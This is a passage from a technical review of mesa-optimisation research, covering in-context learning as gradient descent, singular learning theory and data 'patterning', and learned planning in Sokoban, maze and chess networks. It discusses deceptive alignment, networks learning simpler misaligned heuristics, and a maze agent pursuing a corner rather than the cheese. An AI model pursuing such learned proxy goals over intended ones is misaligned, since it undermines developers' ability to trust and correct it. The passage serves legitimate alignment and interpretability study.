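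This supports the Bayesian account without contradicting the other two. The Bayesian account specifies the best answer, and the others describe ways of computing it. The formula is the same as the mesa-layer's, with $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ in place of $1/\lambda$, and a network might reach its result by gradient steps or by Newton's method. The Bayesian account fails for small networks, which can't compute the best answer and instead produce one that takes less computation.

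Xie and colleagues give the Bayesian account a more distinctive form for language models, arguing that the examples help a model to infer which task it faces (summarised in Ott, 2025, *Context Collapse*). Ott also cites Min and colleagues' finding that the format of a prompt often matters more than whether its examples are correct. This is more consistent with the language model recognising a familiar task than with it fitting a new model, because a model fitted to wrong labels should give wrong answers.

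### Do language models do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The two responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues conclude that equivalence between the two remains an open hypothesis for such models. Their comparison doesn't rule out that LLaMA-7B fits a much smaller model in its activations, but it removes the most direct support for the claim.

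Mathematical equivalence alone can't settle the matter, because it is too easy to obtain. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of any context on a transformer block is the same as that of a small change to the MLP's weights. Let $a$ be the output of attention without the context and $a + \delta$ the output with it. If $W$ is the MLP's first table of weights, then

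$$W(a+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta\, a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\right)a$$

As tokens arrive one by one, the corresponding changes to $W$ can be written as steps of gradient descent. But Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way, by choosing a suitable loss for each step. The result holds even for an untrained network with random weights, and the network never computes the changed weights. The claim that a transformer "does gradient descent" is therefore informative only if the loss measures success at the task, as it does in the regression experiments.

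The equivalence also works in the other direction, since any linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same output as linear attention over all its past training examples. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) use this fact to turn the rules behind MesaNet and DeltaNet into new methods for training ordinary networks.

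Two recent papers make the small experiments more realistic, though neither shows what a language model learns from text. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained one-layer softmax transformers to sort points into classes. The trained networks matched one step of a more flexible kind of gradient descent, with a step size that depends on the context. In this step, each example in effect adds weight to its own class, and examples near the query add more. One could equally describe the network as comparing the query with similar examples. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) prove that a softmax transformer can take one exact gradient descent step per layer on a classification loss. They also prove that training can produce such a layer, but the training signal in their proof is itself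 a step of gradient descent.

### Does this count as search?

The checklist from 2019 requires candidates, an evaluation of them, a selection and an effect on the output. A deep network that takes several steps comes fairly close to meeting it. Its candidates are successive settings of the small model, such as the slopes 1 and 1.5. The unexplained parts of the labels measure how badly the current setting fits, and the network uses them to move to a better one. The evidence for an effect on the output is strong for a single linear layer, because its weights match the construction. For deeper networks, the evidence is mostly probe results and matching error curves, which another algorithm of similar accuracy might also produce.

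Selection is the doubtful part, because gradient descent calculates a direction from one candidate and never compares several. A single layer takes one step from a fixed starting point, so there are no alternatives to select from. An exact least-squares solver finds the optimum, but it doesn't search either by the standard that led Vendrov to exclude Gauss-Jordan elimination. These networks are mesa-optimisers only if repeatedly improving one candidate is enough to qualify.

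Even then, they minimise only the error on examples within one input, and the small model disappears when the input ends. The objective doesn't involve events outside the input, and the network doesn't compare the consequences of possible actions. Such a network is far from the deceptively aligned agent that Hubinger and colleagues described.

An internal objective that was right for the training sequences can still be partly wrong for a new task, and the network may go on optimising it. In the 2023 experiments, von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-trained transformers regression examples in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$. The networks treated every pair of neighbouring items as an example, as they had learned to do, so they also predicted $x_2$ from the unrelated $y_1$. Their error briefly rose before it fell, and they never did as well as proper regression. Training a separator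 token to go between the examples reduced the problem considerably.

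## From 2023: predicting and choosing which algorithm is learned

The work described in the last two sections explained networks after training had finished. A theory of generalisation should also predict which algorithm training will produce, so that developers can change the data to get a different one. One attempt builds on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that Sumio Watanabe has worked on for more than two decades. In 2023, researchers found a practical way to estimate its central quantity in large networks. By 2026, Wang and Murfet were using it to influence which of the two bracket rules a network learns.

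### How much room a solution has

Classical statistics usually assumes that every setting of a model's weights gives a different function. Neural networks break this assumption, and models that do so are called singular. For example, a network's output might depend on two weights only through their sum. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount then leaves the output unchanged, so the best settings form a line rather than a single point. In a singular model, two solutions with the same loss can differ greatly in how many nearby settings work almost as well.

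The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures this. Choose a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. If $\lambda$ is low, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the solution has plenty of room. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves, which makes it a measure of complexity. Some examples with two weights:

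| Loss near the minimum | $\lambda$ | Fall in volume when $\varepsilon$ becomes 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 100 times |
| $(w_1 + w_2)^2$ | 1/2 | 10 times |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | 1/2 | 10 times |
| $w_1^2 w_2^4$ | 1/4 | about 3 times |

A network with $d$ weights that all affect the loss independently, as in the first row, has $\lambda = d/2$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. Making the loss steeper doesn't change $\lambda$, since $100w_1^2 + w_2^2$ also has $\lambda = 1$. Rescaling the layers, which undermined flatness as a measure of simplicity, therefore leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. But $\lambda$ depends on the data, because the data determine which changes to the weights affect the loss.

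### Accuracy against simplicity

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which doesn't settle on one set of weights. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting $w$ and, after $n$ examples, multiplies it by $e^{-nL(w)}$, where $L(w)$ is the average loss. The probability of a solution is the total over the region around it. Settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum keep most of their probability, and they fill a volume proportional to $(1/n)^\lambda$. The total is therefore roughly $e^{-nL} \times n^{-\lambda}$, where $L$ is now the loss at the minimum. Its negative logarithm is called the free energy:

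$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. A higher loss or a higher $\lambda$ raises a solution's free energy, but the loss matters more as $n$ grows, because $n$ grows faster than $\ln n$.

Suppose that one solution has a $\lambda$ lower by 5 and a loss higher by 0.01. It is the more probable one as long as $0.01n < 5 \ln n$, which holds up to about 4,200 examples:

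| Examples | Cost of its higher loss | Gain from its lower $\lambda$ | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 4,400 | 44 | 41.9 | 8 to 1 for the more accurate solution |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | overwhelming for the more accurate solution |

The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the exact crossing point is uncertain, but the change is abrupt. A Bayesian learner in this situation would keep the simple solution for thousands of examples and then switch within a few hundred. If both solutions fit the data equally well, the learner favours the one with the lower $\lambda$ throughout.

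Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this trade-off to argue that correctly specifying what we want from a system may not be enough to align it. Data shape a network's internal structure, which in turn shapes how the network generalises. Suppose developers write thousands of pages describing how a system should behave, and the intended behaviour is the only perfect fit to the resulting data. A cruder heuristic that complies in most of the training cases may still have a much lower $\lambda$, and with a finite amount of data the network may learn that heuristic instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that something similar may have happened to the maze agents that ignored the cheese, since "go to the corner" may be simpler than "go to the cheese".

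The argument establishes only a possibility. Nobody has measured the $\lambda$ of an aligned language model and of a misaligned one with similar loss, so we don't know which is simpler or how much data would be enough. One could also object that developers have got this far by trial and error, without any such theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that tinkering also worked for steam engines until engineers raised pressures and temperatures to extremes, and then fatal accidents made a theory of heat necessary. They accept that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

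### Measuring the coefficient during training

Nobody can calculate $V(\varepsilon)$ directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead start from the trained weights $w^*$ and take many small steps, each combining a gradient step, random noise and a pull back towards $w^*$. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\overline{L(w)} - L(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n}$$

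This shaking raises the loss of a simple solution only a little. In the first example in the table of losses, each of the two weights adds $1/(2n\beta)$ to the average loss, so the estimate is 1, the correct value.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear functions. Mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficient for these networks, and the estimates matched it for networks with up to 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower $\lambda$ estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases. The true coefficient is unknown for such networks, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

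Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed $\lambda$ through the training of a small language model. It had two layers of attention, no MLPs and about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages wherever the curve of $\lambda$ briefly levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model that matched:

| Training steps | What changed |
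|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit, developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning appeared |
| After 17,000 | They found nothing significant |

Other training runs gave similar divisions. Nanda and colleagues had to know the final algorithm before they could track its growth during grokking. Researchers can use $\lambda$ without knowing the algorithm, but it shows only that something has changed, and they still have to find out what. Hoogland and colleagues also looked for the matching changes after they had drawn the boundaries. With many possible measures, some would probably fit any boundary, so this is suggestive evidence and not a strict test.

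One stage, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, doesn't fit the theory well. $\lambda$ fell, but in the usual account a learner moves to more complex solutions as it gets more data. A fall in $\lambda$ at constant loss would lower the free energy, so this is consistent with the formula, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is still missing. In a second model, which they trained on in-context regression, $\lambda$ fell for longer, between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while the model got worse at in-context learning on unusually large inputs. So a lower $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee better out-of-distribution performance.

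The estimates also depend on the sampling settings. If the steps are too large, the estimate diverges. If they are too small, it never settles, and if the pull towards $w^*$ is too weak, the weights move to a different solution. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier in training. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that stable estimates required tuning these settings. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), the sampling is not guaranteed to converge.

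### From reading a network to changing the data

To influence what a network learns, a developer needs to know how each training example affects the competing solutions. Measuring this by retraining the network once per example would take far too long. Susceptibilities estimate the effect from an already trained network, and *Structural Inference* (2025) applies them to small language models.

Let $\phi$ be a property that depends on the weights, such as how much the loss rises when only one attention head's weights vary. Average it over weight settings sampled around the trained ones. The susceptibility of $\phi$ to an example $x$ is the rate at which this average changes when $x$ gets a slightly larger share of the data. It is equal to

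$$\chi_x = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\ \ell_x - L\big)$$

where $\ell_x$ is the loss on $x$, $L$ is the average loss on all the data, and the rate is divided by $n\beta$.

For example, suppose two settings are equally probable, A with $\phi = 1$ and B with $\phi = 3$. On example $x$, A's loss is 0.2 above its average and B's is 0.2 below. The covariance is −0.2, so the susceptibility is 0.2. Giving $x$ a larger share makes B more probable, because B does better on $x$, and this raises the average of $\phi$. The susceptibility can be calculated using only samples from the existing network, without retraining.

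With several properties and many examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$, with a row for each property and a column for each example. A small change $dh$ in the shares of the examples changes the averages by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. Patterning, as Wang and Murfet call it, solves this equation for the data:

$$dh = \chi^{+}\, d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$, which gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. If a single property has susceptibilities 3 and 4 to two examples, the smallest change that raises it by 1 is to increase their shares by 0.12 and 0.16, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. This is exact only for infinitesimal changes.

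### Speeding up and preventing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the same 3-million-weight language model. They measured the susceptibility of each of its 16 attention heads to millions of tokens and looked for the main patterns in the matrix. The strongest pattern accounts for about 96% of the variation. The second accounts for only about 2%, but it links the induction circuit to tokens that continue a repetition of earlier text. (More exactly, it sets the circuit against the rest of the model, and repetitions against word endings.)

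They then trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual towards the loss, with four models for each setting. With a factor of zero, induction heads hardly formed. With a factor of two or four, they formed earlier and became stronger. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a factor of four often had three.

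Predictably, a model without repetitions to learn from fails to develop a circuit for them. The new result is that Wang and Murfet could find the relevant tokens from the measurements without having to define a repetition, although they knew from earlier work which pattern in the matrix to use. Suppressing the circuit also changed how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words, and all the altered models did worse on ordinary text than the unaltered one. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

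### Choosing between the bracket rules

The bracket task is a harder test because both rules fit the training data perfectly. Wang and Murfet wanted to change the proportion of networks that learn each rule, using only strings on which the rules agree. They took the three networks closest to the nesting rule and the three closest to the equal-count rule, and measured their susceptibilities to 1,024 training strings. Here the property was the whole network's loss around its solution, which the estimate of $\lambda$ uses. A string with a much higher susceptibility for one rule should therefore raise that rule's $\lambda$ and make the rule less likely to be learned.

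Two kinds of string that are false under both rules stood out. "Almost nested" strings, like `(()())))`, are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and they had high susceptibilities in the nesting networks. "Almost equal" strings, like `))()()`, have two more brackets of one kind than the other and a running balance that is mostly below zero. Wang and Murfet chose them for their high susceptibility in the equal-count networks.

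They generated about 19,000 strings of each kind and used copies of them to replace many of the ordinary false strings, making two new datasets. They measured $\lambda$ for 15 of the original networks on each dataset, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of held-out strings, such as `())(()`, that a network classifies as false, so the equal-count rule scores 0 and the nesting rule scores 1.

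| Extra strings | Intended effect on $\lambda$ | Measured effect on $\lambda$ | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, almost unchanged for equal-count | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Higher for equal-count | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

As predicted, all 100 networks trained with the almost-nested strings learned the equal-count rule. The correct prediction is impressive because one might have expected near misses to teach a network to check the nesting more carefully.

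The almost-equal strings shifted the networks towards nesting, as intended, but they did so by making the nesting rule simpler, when they were supposed to make the equal-count rule more complex. The equation therefore predicted the direction of the change in behaviour in both cases, but the change in $\lambda$ in only one. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for the equation, which assumes tiny ones.

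The method also required networks that had already learned each rule, and held-out strings that showed which rule each network had learned. A developer who doesn't know the unintended algorithm, or has no example of it, could not use the method in this form.

### Does gradient descent follow the theory?

All of this work assumes that gradient descent tends to find the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis and cite as support Mingard and colleagues' comparison of gradient descent with random sampling. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

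Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment in which Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to learn regression in context. The transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated $\lambda$, and later moved to one with a higher $\lambda$ in which they had memorised the training tasks. The free-energy formula gives the same order if we treat the number of training steps as the number of examples.

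The formula explains the bracket networks less well. When two solutions have equal loss, it gives odds of $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ between them, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in their coefficients. With 200,000 strings, a difference of 1 gives odds of 200,000 to 1, so a Bayesian learner would almost always learn the same rule unless the coefficients were nearly equal. But real networks with the same design learn different rules depending on their starting weights and the order of the strings, neither of which appears in the formula. The formula may therefore be better at predicting which rule a change in the data will make more likely than which rule a particular network will learn. Simon and colleagues favour a different kind of theory, centred on the dynamics of training.

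### Larger models

The first application of patterning to a large model came in September 2026. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, worked with a reward model, a network that scores answers so that a language model can learn to give better ones. Reward models tend to favour long answers with elaborate formatting. Theirs had 9 billion weights, and they tested it on pairs of answers of which one is better. Their target was a lower loss on pairs where the style is misleading and a higher loss on pairs where it helps. They calculated a new weighting for the training pairs and trained again, with five runs for each version:

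| Test pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The worse answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The new model relies much less on style, but it is no better at judging content, since its accuracy on pairs with the same style fell slightly. A more detailed target, which treated subjects such as code and mathematics separately, gave a smaller gain on the misleading pairs (10.2 percentage points) but raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. It also lowered the score on a different benchmark by 4.3 points.

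The weighting worked without recalculation on related models with 2 billion and 27 billion weights, and partly on a model from another family. This suggests that it captures something about the data and not just about one network. Wang and colleagues also traced an unwanted side effect on safety questions to a small group of training pairs. But they targeted benchmark losses rather than a known circuit or algorithm, so the experiment is good evidence that susceptibilities help in choosing data for a large model, but much weaker evidence that they can be used to choose its internal mechanism.

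In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether the theory's measurements agree with a known circuit in a larger model. Pythia-1B is a language model with a billion weights and 154 public training snapshots. The researchers gave it strings with several types of bracket, in which each closing bracket must match the latest unclosed one. They used interventions such as ablation to identify 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs as the circuit for this task. They measured the shape of the loss around each component only after identifying the circuit.

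Ji and colleagues found that the usual way of sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size. This was far enough to change the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the solution they started from. When the samples stayed close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the correction was typically about 0.03%. This is a problem for $\lambda$, because the main reason for using it was to capture what curvature misses.

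When a component's curvature changed between snapshots, the effect of ablating it tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, since it was still 0.50 when they compared each component's curvature with the typical ablation effect of all components. For the finished model, a local estimate of $\lambda$ ranked the components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, for which they had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

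## From 2019: planning inside a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. A push that looks like progress may also block another box's only path. No known method solves all Sokoban levels efficiently, and researchers often use the game to test planning algorithms. Sokoban is a better place to look for learned search than modular addition, which requires no search, or in-context regression, where the network improves a single candidate solution and takes no actions.

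### Behaviour that looks like planning

Programs that plan usually contain a model of the game, which predicts the board after each move, and a search algorithm that uses the model. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network with neither built in. The reward was 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for every step. Each level had four boxes on a board that measured 10×10 squares including the outer wall.

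The network stores a list of activations for every square of the board. Each of its three main layers updates a square's activations mostly from those of the square itself and its eight neighbours. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Activations carry over from one move to the next, so a computation can continue over many moves.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour alone. The network solved 99% of new levels after a billion training steps, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in model of the game. This is weak evidence of planning, because an ordinary deep network without recurrence reached 96%. Stronger evidence came from making the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, after which it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty despite receiving no new information. Taufeeque,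 Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and measured a gain of 4.7% from six of these "thinking steps".

They also noticed that the agent often walked in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduced its reward. Giving it six thinking steps at the start prevented about 75% of the circles in the first five moves. When they retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it stood still instead of taking many of the circling steps. Training had apparently favoured circling because it gives the network time to compute.

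*Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 forum post about this work, already called the network a mesa-optimiser. A commenter asked what evidence showed that the network used the extra time to search rather than to extract more complicated features from the board, as a deeper network would. The network's behaviour alone couldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Reading and changing the plan

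In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of their own copy of the network. To count as a planner, it had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained a probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. A second probe did the same for the agent's own movements. Each probe read only one layer's 32 activations for the square, and did far better than a similar probe that read the board directly.

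The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When the agent stood still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. In some levels, a short but impossible route appeared first, and a longer, possible one then replaced it. Bush and colleagues' main evidence that the network evaluates plans was a set of such examples, which they interpreted by eye.

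Their evidence that the plans affect behaviour is stronger. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's "never" direction to the activations on the short route and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits, and after edits of similar size in random directions.

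| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe edit | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, probe edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

They also tested snapshots from the first 50 million steps of training. The network began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once the probes could read its plans well. Together with the edits, this largely answers the commenter, since the extra time improves a representation of future moves that the agent acts on.

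The edits work less well on ordinary levels. On difficult ones, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked without an obvious dead end. Editing the agent's own movements worked in only 7.1% of cases. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

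AI systems can now repeat much of this analysis. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI research agents the game, the trained network and the question of whether it plans, but no access to the web. The agents recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings on average. They were better at probing than at interventions, and they missed that the network plans from both ends. The original paper had been public since April 2025, so the models' training data may have included it.

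### How the network builds a route

A probe shows what the plan is but not how the network computes it. In a 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the computation by examining the network's weights. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square. Some are path channels, each for one direction (up, down, left or right). A high activation in a path channel means that a box on that square will get pushed in that direction. Similar channels represent the agent's movements.

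The layers update these grids with kernels, which are small tables of weights that compute a square's new activation from its neighbourhood. The main steps are:

1. The input layers put the first activations into the path channels, near the boxes and targets.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each path. In the channel for pushing right, a forward kernel passes activation to the square on the right, where the box would land. A backward kernel passes it to the square on the left, from which a box would arrive. Other, weaker kernels start a turn by activating the channel for a different direction.
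3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The extension kernels spread these along the path just as they spread positive ones, which erases the blocked section and allows another route to grow.
4. If several directions are active on one square, their channels suppress each other until only the strongest remains. This is the winner-takes-all step.
5. Further channels turn the box's route into movements for the agent, which has to stand behind the box to push it, and extract the next move.

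The second step amounts to part of a model of the game, because the kernels encode where a push moves a box. Guez and colleagues did not build such a model into the network, but it learned part of one during training.

A box may need to cross the same square twice in different directions. To handle this, the network uses short-term channels for roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels for those 10 to 50 steps ahead. The long-term channels don't take part in the winner-takes-all step, so an imminent move doesn't erase a later one. Once the agent has made the first move, the second passes into a short-term channel.

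Suppose a box B can reach its target T by two equally short routes, with each arrow showing the direction of a push from that square:

```
B → → ↓
↓     ↓
↓     ↓
→ → → T
```

In Taufeeque and colleagues' version of this case, both routes were visible by the second tick. On the box's square, the channels for "down" and "right" had similar activations. The extension kernels kept lengthening both routes while the two channels suppressed each other. By the sixth tick the "down" channel was dominant, because its self-reinforcing kernel happens to be slightly stronger. The extension kernels then spread this result along the routes, strengthening the "down" route and removing the "right" one.

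A simplified calculation shows how a small lead can settle the matter. Let each channel's new activation be 1.5 times its old one minus half of the other's. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, the gap doubles with every update:

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active and the network failed to choose.

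### Testing the mechanism

They sorted the 96 channels into 59 that carry the plan and 37 that don't. Replacing the activations of the 59 with values cached from a single step cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Replacing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of planning channels doesn't explain the gap.

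The researchers first tested the pruning step on a 20×20 level. A path growing back from the target ran into a wall, turned, and met another wall. Negative activation then spread back along it to an earlier junction, where a different branch took over and reached the box. When they forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the path stayed and the network tried to connect it through the wall. They repeated this on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade next to a negative square. Making that square positive preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower partly because the winner-takes-all step also produces negative activations in those channels.

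Large boards were a harder test. The network's final layers accept only 10×10 boards, but the 2024 study had replaced them with a small probe that works at any size. The network could then solve zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed on all larger ones, however many thinking steps it got. It failed because activations in the path channels faded as a path grew longer, since training had made the kernels strong enough only for short distances. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level with the blocked path. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on that 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic. This is some of the best evidence for the mechanism, because the explanation accounted for a failure and led to a repair that worked without retraining.

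Four more networks with different random starting weights also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. In the main network, this pattern appeared within the first 19 million of two billion training steps.

Even so, the explanation is incomplete. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how the network chooses when to switch. Moving the agent by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason. The mechanism explains much more about how the network finds a route for one box than about how it coordinates four, which is a large part of what makes Sokoban hard.

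### Is this a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. "Agentic" distinguishes it from the transformers that fit a regression model in context, because its candidates are courses of action in an environment. The checklist based on the 2019 definition gives a mixed result:

| Part | Evidence for it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
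| Candidates | Two routes for the same box are active at once | They are routes for single boxes, and no one has found competing solutions to a whole level |
| Evaluation | Targets add positive activation and obstacles negative | The activations don't measure the reward that a route would earn |
| Selection | Without the kernels between directions, both routes survive | An arbitrary difference in weights can settle the choice |
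| Causal effect | Editing the plan changes the agent's moves | Edits succeed less often on ordinary levels |

Evaluation is the weakest part. In this version of the game, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so longer routes should have lower value, but the path activations don't include this penalty. The network still tends to choose short routes, because paths grow at a limited speed and a short one usually connects first. To check this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when they connected. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter one.

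A search can find the shortest route without calculating or comparing lengths. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, does this by extending all routes one square at a time and returning the first to arrive. So the network's indirect preference for short routes is no reason to deny that it searches.

It is less clear whether the network has an objective of its own. In an ordinary route planner, a programmer could replace distance with fuel consumption and leave the search unchanged. Nobody has found a component of the Sokoban network that would allow such a replacement. The aim of joining boxes to targets is built into the weights that start and extend the paths, and the preference for short routes comes from the paths' timing. The 2024 study used a probe to look for the value of a plan, didn't find it, and tentatively concluded that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick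 the one with the highest value. The later discovery of competing routes contradicted the claim about generating several plans, but the claim about value still has some force. Even in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim only to have found "sort of a value function".

Taufeeque and colleagues treat the missing step cost as a harmless difference between the learned objective and the reward, of the kind that the 2019 hypothesis predicted. The experiments fit equally well with the network being a planner that has no separate objective and happens to suit the reward. Which description is better depends on how explicitly a network must represent an objective to count as having one. There is good evidence that the network learned to search, but much weaker evidence that it has a goal that could be combined with a different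 search, or a search that could serve a different goal.

*A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes a simpler network that learned to mark the path between two points in a maze. It appears to fill in the maze from its dead ends until only the path is left. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it works for any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too narrow for it to reveal much about more capable mesa-optimisers. The Sokoban network is considerably more sophisticated, since it handles obstacles, turns and competing routes, but its known mechanism also serves only one kind of goal.

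### A target that can be moved

Mini and colleagues' results for the maze agent are almost the opposite. They found where the network represents its target, but not how it finds a route there. Changing one activation in one of the eleven cheese-tracking channels often redirected the agent, so the target is at least partly separate from whatever produces the route. Redirecting a network's behaviour without retraining it would require such a separation.

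Mini and colleagues could only partly control where the agent went. They measured their control by the typical probability of each move along the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that they hadn't found. The agent was also harder to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been in training. Editing the cheese channels moves one target but doesn't remove the network's tendency to head for that corner.

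## From 2024: look-ahead inside a chess network

The Sokoban and maze agents were research models that played simple games. Leela Chess Zero is one of the strongest chess engines in the world, and its developers built it to win. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written program that explores possible continuations. The network has a policy output, which gives a probability for every legal move, and a value output, which gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move $a$ with the highest

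$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move $a$, and $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for that move. The search has tried this move $n(a)$ times and all moves together $N$ times, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. Moves with good results get more visits, and so do rarely tried moves with a high policy probability. After the search, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

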